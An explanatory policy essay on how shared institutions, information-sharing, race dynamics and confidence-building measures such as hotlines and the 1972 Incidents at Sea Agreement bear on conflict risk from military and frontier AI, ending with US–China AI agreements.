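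*Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict* (2019) examines clusters of states linked by cooperation agreements. In its most optimistic model, states in the same cluster were no less likely to start a conflict, and in a more pessimistic one they were more likely to. But clusters based on how states voted and spoke at the United Nations were associated with less conflict. The paper suggests that governments may sign agreements to manage contentious issues, or that states which deal with each other often have more chances to fall out.

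### Fragmentation of the whole system

The strongest correlation in this literature concerns the world as a whole. In *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System*, Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha (2014) built a network for each year with layers for trade, shared organisations and democracy. They measured how divided each network was, using a version of modularity that covers all three layers, and compared this with the rate of new violent disputes in the following year. Between 1949 and 2000, greater division tended to be followed by a higher rate of new disputes, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match.

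A model using only the fragmentation measure and the previous year's conflict explained 52% of the variation. A model that left out fragmentation but included measures of alliances, great-power blocs and shifts in military capability explained 46%. Trade and organisations accounted for most of the fragmentation measure, and democracy for very little. According to PsyPost's *Sorry Kant study shows democratic peace does not prevent international conflict*, the new model predicted worldwide conflict 13% better than a standard model at one year ahead, and 47% better at five and ten years ahead.

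Cranmer and colleagues tested whether past fragmentation helped to predict conflict, and vice versa. Fragmentation predicted conflict for up to seven years, but conflict did not predict fragmentation. This is evidence against the simplest reverse explanation, in which wars break up trade and organisations.

This is still weak evidence that fragmentation causes conflict. There is only one international system, so half a century of yearly data gives about 50 observations. Fragmentation and conflict also both followed long-term trends, so they could be closely correlated because something else drove both. For example, the end of colonial empires more than doubled the number of states and changed which states had reason to fight each other. Cranmer and colleagues adjust for the number of pairs of states, but that does not remove every effect of decolonization.

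### Do organisations cause peace, or does peace cause organisations?

States choose which organisations to join, and they often join with states they already expect to get on with. Russett and colleagues give the example of the European Union and its predecessors, whose members deepened their ties both because they wanted peace and because they had become confident that it would last.

Russett and colleagues tested for this reverse effect by building a second model to explain shared memberships. A pair that had been in a dispute the year before had about two fewer organisations in common, after allowing for democracy, trade, alliances, distance and income. They take this as a sign that peace and organisations reinforce each other. They also tried three methods of estimating both effects together, but the results conflicted, even on whether effects were positive or negative.

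Researchers usually measure shared memberships a year before the disputes they study, but this helps only a little in showing whether memberships prevent disputes. Friendship and hostility between states can last for decades, so last year's memberships may reflect the good relations that also prevented a dispute this year.

Reverse causation can also make organisations look less effective than they are, because governments sometimes create them in response to bad relations. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery describe early work by Singer and Wallace, which found that governments tended to create organisations when wars ended, but found very little evidence that organisations made states less likely to go to war.

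All these studies also use a crude measure of conflict. Most count a year with a naval stand-off and a year of full-scale war equally, as a dispute. Fewer disputes need not mean fewer wars, because wars are rare and may have different causes from lesser disputes. Russett and colleagues also lacked trade data for North Korea and North Vietnam, so their sample left out the most obvious conflicts of the Korean and Vietnam wars. They think this weakened their result, since the opponents in those wars had few organisations in common.

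The studies make it credible that shared institutions modestly reduce the risk of conflict, particularly for capable organisations and well-connected pairs of states, but 23% is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size. Tracing what an organisation did during particular crises would be a better test than adding another control variable to the same data.

### What could carry over to AI

Most of the AI arrangements now attracting attention would not appear in these counts. The incident channel between the United States and China has only two parties, and Russett and colleagues left out bilateral organisations. REAIM is a series of summits, not an organisation. An AI accident would not count as a dispute either, because their data cover only acts that were "not accidental" and that a government had approved. If an AI agent strayed into a foreign hospital, the episode would be recorded only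 if the hospital's government responded with military force or a threat of it.

The findings on indirect ties are the most likely to apply to AI-driven conflict, because they do not depend on an organisation having strong powers or dealing with security. States that distrust each other on AI still meet in many other bodies, and third countries already connect them. A middle power with good relations on both sides could pass on a technical explanation or propose an outside investigation, but it would have to act quickly. The disputes in these studies unfolded over days or months, but an automated exchange may end before a message gets through two foreign ministries.

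The results on capable and cohesive organisations are harder to apply to AI. The rivals whose conflict would be most dangerous disagree about a great deal, and the bodies in which they discuss AI have little power to enforce promises. Shannon and colleagues found that the organisations that shortened disputes were those designed to address commitment problems, whereas AI arrangements so far mostly exchange information. An AI body that could verify compliance with limits would be more like the organisations that produced the favourable results.

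Defence cooperation agreements are a reasonable guide to how friendly governments might share military AI research or test systems together. They are a weaker guide to cooperation between rivals, who are unlikely to show each other classified work. If such cooperation develops only within existing blocs, it will also create no new links between them. In the five-state example, A can still reach D only through C, no matter how many institutions A, B and C found together.

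## When does sharing information make conflict less likely?

Sharing information makes war less likely when it corrects a misjudgement that would have led to one, but the state that holds the information often loses by sharing it. In a race to build a dangerous technology, openness can make rivals more careful or push them to cut corners, depending mainly on how close the race is and how much a small lead is worth. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, so its reliability depends on their assumptions.

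### A bargain with one secret

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each side 10. A has an AI system that directs its missiles. A would win a war 80% of the time if the system works and 50% of the time if it fails. A has tested the system and knows whether it works, but B can only guess.

B offers A a share of the 100. A accepts if the offer is at least as good as fighting, and otherwise goes to war. For either state, fighting is worth 100 times its chance of winning, minus the 10 it loses whoever wins.

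| | A's system fails | A's system works |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff from war | 40 | 70 |
| B's payoff from war | 40 | 10 |
| B's payoff if it offers 40 | 60 (A accepts) | 10 (A fights) |
| B's payoff if it offers 70 | 30 (A accepts) | 30 (A accepts) |

Offering 70 always brings peace and leaves B with 30. Offering 40 is a gamble. If p is the probability that the system works, the gamble gives B an average of

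60 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 60 − 50p

The low offer is worth more than 30 to B on average whenever p, B's estimate of the chance that the system works, is below 0.6. If p is 0.3, the offer is worth 45 on average, so B makes it. If that estimate is right, war follows 30% of the time.

B takes this risk knowingly. Fearon finds the same trade-off in a more general model. There, a state that does not know how costly its rival would find a war usually demands enough to create some risk of fighting.

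Now suppose A can prove whether its system works. B offers 70 if it does and 40 if it does not, A accepts either way, and the war never happens. B's average payoff rises from 45 to 51. A gains nothing, because it still gets 70 with a working system and 40 with a faulty one. B gets the whole benefit of avoiding war because it makes the only offer.

A's word would not be enough, because A would claim to have a working system whether or not it had one. In Fearon's example from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A costly signal, such as mobilising troops, is more convincing because a less determined state might not send it, but it can also make war more likely.

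However, *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) argues that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without using many resources. For example, A could test its system in front of foreign observers. If proof takes few resources, the main obstacle to providing it is the information it gives away.

### Why a strong state may stay silent

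Suppose the demonstration also shows B how the system chooses its targets. B builds decoys, and A's chance of winning falls from 80% to 60%. Fighting is now worth only 50 to A, so B offers 50. A would get 70 by keeping the secret and going to war. A therefore keeps the secret and fights, even though the two states would have 100 between them in peace and only 80 after a war.

B would be willing to promise A 70 in return for the demonstration, since it would keep 30, which is better than the 10 it gets from war. But once B has seen the system and built its decoys, it has no reason to give A more than 50. A can foresee this, so it refuses to demonstrate the system. The problem of private information has become a commitment problem, and exchanging information cannot solve it unless something holds B to its promise.

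Even if A can bargain for half of the 20 that peace saves, it would get only 60 by revealing the system, which is still less than 70. A would gain from revealing it only if B's countermeasures cut A's chance of winning by less than ten percentage points.

In Fearon's account, the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 followed a similar pattern. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia believed it was stronger and refused them. To explain why Russia was wrong, Japan might have had to reveal the plan on which its chances depended.

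States sometimes reveal secret weapons. According to Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, they are more likely to do so when the capability could be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to find a countermeasure. The second condition is difficult for military AI to meet, because a rival that learns how a system recognises its targets may be able to deceive it. A state could reduce this risk by proving that its system works without showing how, for example by releasing a test score but not the program.

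States also choose what to show. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes how China and Russia selectively disclose advanced weapons to gain an advantage and make rivals revise their military assessments. A rival that sees only a state's successes may overestimate its other capabilities.

Partial information can lead to a war that would not have happened without it. Suppose B first thinks there is a 70% chance that A's system works. B offers 70, and there is no war. Then an intelligence report lowers B's estimate to 50%. The low offer is now worth 35 to B on average, more than the 30 it would keep by offering 70, so B makes the low offer, and war follows half the time. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, three researchers at Caltech, find a related effect in a model where states can pay to learn privately. The risk of conflict is highest when learning is moderately costly, even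 though cheaper learning leads states to learn more and creates a greater imbalance in what the two sides know.

### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

In the bargaining example, the AI system already exists. When states are still racing to build one, what they know about each other also affects how carefully they build it. In the two main models of such races, a "disaster" is a failure of the technology that harms everyone, and war is not included. Such a failure could still lead to conflict if a government mistook it for an attack.

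Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, its AI has a 90% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

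A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. If enmity is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do.

The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The middle columns show one pair of teams that are almost equal and another that are far apart.

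| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.4 | Capabilities 1.5 and 0.3 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 0% | 42% |

Two teams that know nothing each expect an even chance of winning. If either reduced its safety slightly, it would gain no more from the better chance of winning than it would lose from the higher risk of disaster, so both stay fully safe.

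A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win, while weak teams take more risks. The stronger team always wins, so the result is most dangerous when both teams are weak.

When both teams' capabilities are known, the gap between them determines how much safety the leader can keep. With enmity at 1, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, so it does. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, while a lead of 1 or more allows total safety. Openness therefore makes races safer when one team is far ahead but much more dangerous when the teams are close, and in this example the added danger outweighs the added safety on average. But Armstrong and colleagues find that openness can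 be safer than private knowledge if enmity is lower and differences in capability are small.

### What luck changes

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. They keep the basic trade-off between safety and speed, but turn the two scores into chances of winning:

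state 1's chance of winning = e^(m × score 1) / (e^(m × score 1) + e^(m × score 2))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each side is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the same as the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Cutting corners on safety is tempting only in a decisive race, meaning one with a high m. If one of two equal states cuts its safety level by 0.1, its AI becomes ten percentage points more likely to cause a disaster if that state wins. In exchange, the state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6, and to 99% when m is 50.

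The effect of openness also depends on decisiveness (m). In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, two states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because sacrificing safety no longer gives them much advantage. With private knowledge, weak states change their behaviour more slowly, and continue to take risks they might have avoided had they known how far behind they were.

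The two models therefore disagree mainly because one leaves out luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the right approach is clear. They cite early work on the atomic bomb, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing key results on nuclear fission. If AI follows this pattern, sharing capabilities is safest early on and becomes more dangerous as the race nears its end. But nobody has a way to measure m for AI, so the threshold of 6 can't be applied in practice.

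Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in the late 1950s that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had shared its real capabilities.

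The United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Accurate information about a large gap did not end the build-up, so this case supports openness less than it seems to. The case also concerns the number of missiles, whereas the model is about precautions during development. There is only one historical case for each combination, which is enough to illustrate the theory but too few to test it.

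*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that falling behind leads human players to make less safe choices. This is a reason to doubt that a state will calmly give up when it learns it is far behind, although the race was highly simplified and the analysis was exploratory.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In the models described so far, each side chooses its safety level once, but real governments and companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any time, and suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms do at full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently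 end their profits. They can either race or advance only as fast as safety research.

In this model, the threat that a rival will race in response can keep a firm from cheating. But firms develop AI models internally before deploying them, so cheating can stay hidden for a while. If safety research moves at half of full speed and new AI models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

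How much this delay matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing however quickly they detect cheating. If it is high, they can sustain it at any delay. In between, they can sustain it only up to a certain delay, beyond which a firm does better by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment. But mutual racing remains a stable outcome at every delay, so faster disclosure can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

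In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival notices only after a random delay. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster, because neither can count on the other to respond in time if it stops. Trust also matters. If both firms think it likely that their rival will never stop, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, moderately faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

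Another recent model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), gives two states a choice between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A front-runner sure of winning might race, but neither state can be sure because the technology is uncertain. Ignorance about the technology itself can encourage caution, as in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A shared technical assessment that removed this doubt would not necessarily make the race safer.

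### Which information to share

The models support sharing some kinds of information much more strongly than others. The list runs from the strongest case to the weakest.

1. Safety methods, such as ways to test a model or keep an agent within its instructions. In the race models, states take risks because precautions slow them down, so a method that makes precautions cheaper should help everyone. There are two complications. States may respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly, which can weaken or reverse the benefit, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Some methods also make AI more capable, and sharing them could turn an unequal race into a close one.

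2. Incidents. An account of an accident, backed by evidence, can head off retaliation and usually gives a rival little military advantage, provided that someone has fixed the weakness involved. Incident reports may help in a race too. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher risk of disaster favours pacing, so reports that show both sides a danger they had underestimated could make restraint easier.

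3. Deployments, including how far a state's internal models are ahead of those in use. Prompt notice shortens the time in which a rival can cheat unseen, though the benefit may come only once detection is fast enough. For military systems, a state can announce that it has put a new type into service without disclosing where it is or how it works, since those details would help an attacker.

4. Intentions. Statements about intentions are easy to make and hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise runs into Powell's commitment problem, and a later government may also want different things. But rivals may also doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or that the United States would use it in this way. Modest reassurance might then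 be enough to prevent an early strike.

5. Capabilities. The bargaining example favours revealing military strength if the rival cannot use the information to reduce it. The race models favour openness when rivals are far apart or luck matters a great deal, and secrecy when they are close and a small lead decides the outcome. A leader can also offer something in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries, but where the rewards of leading are high, this works only for certain sizes of gap.

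The states also cannot know whether the gap between their capabilities is wide enough for openness to be safe until they have compared them. They could ask a neutral body to make the comparison and publish the result only if the gap is wide. But if the body then published nothing, both states would know that the race was close.

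## Which confidence-building measures have worked, and which suit AI?

The best-documented success is the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, under which American and Soviet naval officers followed written rules and met every year to discuss breaches. Hotlines have a more mixed record, because leaders can use them for threats or decline to answer. For AI, the most promising proposals are prompt notice of incidents and rules for how autonomous vehicles behave near foreign forces, provided that officials also meet regularly to review what went wrong.

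### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders sometimes took many hours to arrive. Two months later the United States proposed a direct link, and the line opened in August 1963. Miller notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) that the same idea had made no progress in 1958, before both leaderships had faced a real prospect of nuclear war.

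The line carried written messages. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two governments rejected a telephone because a conversation would have depended on rapid translation, while a written message gave leaders time to read it carefully before replying.

The Washington–Moscow hotline had its first serious test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. Their leaders exchanged 20 messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. President Johnson used the hotline to assure Moscow that the United States also wanted Israel to stop. But on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that Johnson's account of Israeli actions was wrong, and threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours. Johnson sent the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast in response. The crisis eased at least partly because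 Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, consider it a poor channel for crisis negotiation that works less well when ordinary diplomacy cannot match its speed. Later leaders also used it to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

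Neither Washington nor Moscow has released an official list of the hotline's uses, so outsiders cannot compare the crises it calmed with those it made worse. The absence of war between the superpowers after the hotline was set up in 1963 does not show that it worked, because they had not gone to war with each other before then either.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and each side's aircraft flew threateningly close to the other's ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes of the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. The 1972 agreement required commanders to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals, and refrain from simulated attacks and aerobatics over ships. It also required three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, reports of incidents through naval attachés, and an annual review, according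 to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the two countries' 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

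The agreement probably did not cause the whole fall. The two countries signed it at a 1972 summit that also produced their first treaty on strategic arms, so relations were improving anyway. Later that year, governments also adopted new international rules for preventing collisions. Pedrozo takes the count itself from a 2009 article.

Stronger evidence comes from the years when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser argued that the review existed to deal with such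 violations. The American delegation went to Moscow as planned, though it declined the more lavish entertainment and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped, according to an American admiral quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Earlier that year Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the Soviets had dropped certain kinds of harassment after Americans raised them at the annual meetings. The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

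Most of this testimony comes from American officials who valued the agreement. Incidents also never stopped completely, and in 1988 ships of the two navies bumped each other near Crimea. But the U.S. Navy was still holding the annual meetings with Russia in 2019, long after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Routine notices between Russia and the West

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Their staff exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, while heads of government use the hotline. The US State Department counted more than 25,000 notifications exchanged under the New START treaty alone between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. This shows that rivals can make disclosure routine, but the count doesn't measure how many misunderstandings it prevented. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after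 invading Ukraine, and stopped sending the treaty's notices.

The Vienna Document applies to the members of the OSCE, a security organisation that includes Russia, the United States and nearly every European country. Under the 2011 version, states exchange information about their armed forces, defence budgets and planned weapons, and give notice of large exercises. They also show one another new types of major weapons and explain hazardous military incidents. The document's effect is hard to measure because the first version dates from 1990, when the Cold War was ending and Europe was becoming safer for other reasons.

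In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedures to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia gave no explanation, invaded within two weeks, and later stopped participating in the document. Clearer information could not have prevented this war, because Russia had not misread anything. The request may still have been useful as a warning. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such measures help states notice when another's behaviour does not fit its commitments.

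### Why similar agreements had different results

The United States and China have had a hotline between their governments since 1998, when they also set up annual talks on maritime safety. In 2014 and 2015 they added detailed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Incidents still occurred after 1998. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships stopped directly in front of an American surveillance ship, the USNS Impeccable, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

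In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused to take a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues collected explanations from researchers at the time. Some thought the Chinese military saw such channels as a disadvantage because they made brazen behaviour seem normal. Another suggested Chinese officers avoid bringing bad news to their superiors for fear of blame. These are outsiders' guesses, but either would explain why the Chinese military didn't answer a working line.

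Chinese officers have left calls unanswered, and North Korea ignored South Korea's for almost two years from February 2016. South Korea and China set up hotlines between their navies and air forces in 2008, but the Arms Control Association reports that they had rarely used them and had never tested them in a simulated crisis.

The US–China agreements have a poor record even though much of their wording copies the 1972 US–Soviet accord. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes this to different circumstances. American and Soviet officers both wanted their fleets to sail freely around the world, so they could agree on how to pass each other safely. The United States considers its military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of China's coast lawful, but China objects to it, and rules about safe distances cannot settle that dispute.

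Privacy also helped the Soviet and American navies. They documented violations quietly and kept their meetings out of the news. A Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules, and promised to punish him. Such an admission is much harder to make once a video of the incident is on social media.

The 1972 agreement also carried more political authority, because its signatories acted for their heads of government. The later accords with China bind only the two defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to reopen the military channels.

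Pedrozo also points out that an agreement between navies would not bind China's fisheries and maritime agencies, which carried out most Chinese harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009. Pedrozo thinks the 1972 agreement raised the Soviet Navy's prestige at home and abroad, which gave its officers a reason to preserve the agreement.

There are too few cases to show which of these conditions matters most. A measure can be useful even if fighting breaks out. Indian and Chinese soldiers clashed on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements, but mostly avoided firearms, as the agreements required. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre write in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that this probably reduced the number of deaths.

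### The objection that nobody can count software

Inspectors cannot count software the way they count tanks, which is a serious problem for any treaty that limits AI capabilities. This problem matters much less for confidence-building measures, many of which do not involve counting. The Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated only what ships and aircraft did, without limiting the size or weapons of either navy.

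*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) uses a distinction from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, between capability-based and behaviour-based measures. Capability-based measures deal with tangible and technical matters, such as data exchanges and verification. Behaviour-based measures are diplomatic practices, such as hotlines and regular talks. Capability-based measures are much harder to apply to software, but software hardly affects officials' ability to talk.

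Horowitz and Scharre add that a state can tell whether a foreign drone follows agreed rules by watching how it behaves, without reading its code. Miotto similarly argues that if a state sends a self-navigating surveillance drone along its border, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works.

This answer applies better to vehicles than to other uses of AI. A program that advises a general has no outward behaviour for a rival to watch, and an agent inside a computer network may leave only ambiguous traces. Even a drone that keeps its distance in peacetime may have a different setting for war. Limits on these hidden features would need technical verification.

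### Six proposals for AI

The proposals below differ in how much they reveal and in which of the routes to conflict they address.

| Measure | What states exchange | Cost in secrecy | Route to conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on nuclear weapons | A promise that people will make every launch decision | Very low | Automated escalation |
| Notice of tests and exercises | Time, place and type of system | Moderate, since it shows what a state is developing | Misread activity; misjudged strength |
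| Marking of autonomous vehicles | A visible or radio signal of how independently a vehicle acts | Moderate, since an enemy could exploit it | An accident taken for an attack |
| Testing standards | Methods and approval procedures | Low if states withhold results | Accidents caused by unreliable systems |
| Joint crisis exercises | How officials would respond to an imagined incident | Low to moderate, depending on who attends | Misread intentions; slow communication |
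| Incident notification | What happened, which system was involved and whether anyone ordered it | Moderate, since it can expose a weakness | An accident taken for an attack |

A declaration on human control would rule out a "dead hand", a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. Horowitz and Scharre expect little harm from cheating, because states would probably sign only if the promise matched what they already did. For the same reason, a declaration may change little. It could even do harm if automatic retaliation reassures a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. Without it, that government might launch too early on a false alarm. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest keeping a crew on any aircraft or submarine that carries nuclear weapons, which is more specific than a general promise and probably easier to observe.

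Notice of tests and exercises is the oldest of these measures. Miotto proposes that states add AI to what they already tell one another about military budgets, research and doctrine. They could also demonstrate new equipment, for example by letting foreign officers watch an armoured vehicle choose its own path, without revealing the algorithm or training data. Experience with cyber weapons suggests that rivals may be willing to exchange doctrines but are unlikely to let each other observe exercises. States would also have to agree on what requires notice. A large troop exercise is easy to define, whereas a major test of military software may take place entirely inside a data centre.

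Marking, which could use paint, lights, flags or a radio signal, is meant to show a commander who meets a foreign drone whether a person is controlling it. Even experts can find this hard to establish afterwards. A UN report in 2021 described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon, and Shoker and colleagues note that the description caused much controversy. But Horowitz and Scharre warn that states might use marks to deceive, and that a mark which others trust but misunderstand could be worse than none. Even operators of automated systems have misunderstood what their systems would do, and a foreign observer knows far less. A mark could also invite attack, since shooting at a vehicle known to have nobody aboard or in control may seem less serious.

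Marking makes more sense as part of a wider agreement on behaviour. Horowitz and Scharre propose an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 accord, with rules for encounters, advance information about deployments in disputed areas, and a way to consult when something goes wrong. States could also keep autonomous vehicles out of some areas, though they may resist this in territory they claim.

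The best rules would be ones that each side has its own reasons to keep. For instance, each state could announce that its autonomous vehicles will fire only if fired upon. If every state kept to this, no vehicle would start an exchange. Horowitz and Scharre also describe how such rules can collapse when technology changes. Older laws of naval warfare restricted attacks on merchant ships, but submarines in the First World War could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves, so commanders stopped complying. An AI agreement would therefore need regular revision, which is another reason to hold an annual meeting. There has been some Chinese interest in the idea. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, recommended confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

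Common testing standards would make accidents less likely. A state could publish how it tests and approves military AI without publishing the results, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps its reviews private. Shoker and colleagues suggest the even smaller step of naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability. Romansky points out that military AI uses the same techniques as civilian AI, so governments can borrow from civilian regulation. The main drawback is that better testing also gives a rival better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a reliable enemy system or an accident-prone one is more dangerous. Miotto adds that experts are unsure whether testing can show that military AI will behave as intended, so a shared standard might create false confidence.

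In a joint crisis exercise, officials or experts from rival countries work through an imagined emergency together. They learn whom the other side would call, who can authorise a reply and how long it would take. Such an exercise could have revealed weaknesses in the communication lines between South Korea and China before a real crisis did. The large existing exercises mostly involve friendly countries. Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO-accredited centre, drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Shoker and colleagues think rivals could begin with unofficial experts, but acknowledge that even a simulation is hard to organise when trust is low. Unofficial participants have fewer secrets to give away, but they would not be the ones answering calls in a real crisis.

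Incident notification, the purpose of the US–China incident channel, suits the accidents that AI systems have already caused. The Vienna Document offers a model. Under it, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident informs the other states through a contact point named in advance. An affected state can ask for an explanation, and all the states can discuss the incident later. Miotto applies this to a drone that strays into a rival's airspace after its navigation fails.

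Shoker and colleagues list questions that any such arrangement must settle, including what counts as an incident and how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Their account of a 1988 accident shows that a useful report to the other country would have to cover both the machine's error and the crew's. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the plane as military and later as civilian, but the crew accepted the first reading. The commander of another ship nearby had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he kept quiet because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement.

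The hardest part of incident notification may be covering everyone who could cause an incident. An agreement between armed forces would not cover an AI agent deployed by a private company, just as one between navies would not have covered China's fishing boats. Governments would have to require companies to report incidents too, and authorize the officials who receive these reports to contact the other state without waiting for political approval.

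## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the American side, their leaders have also agreed that people must be involved in major military actions. None of these agreements is a treaty, and the two governments have published only a few sentences about them. They have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call.

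### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

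In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement may last longer as a result, because neither side has a concession to withdraw when relations worsen.

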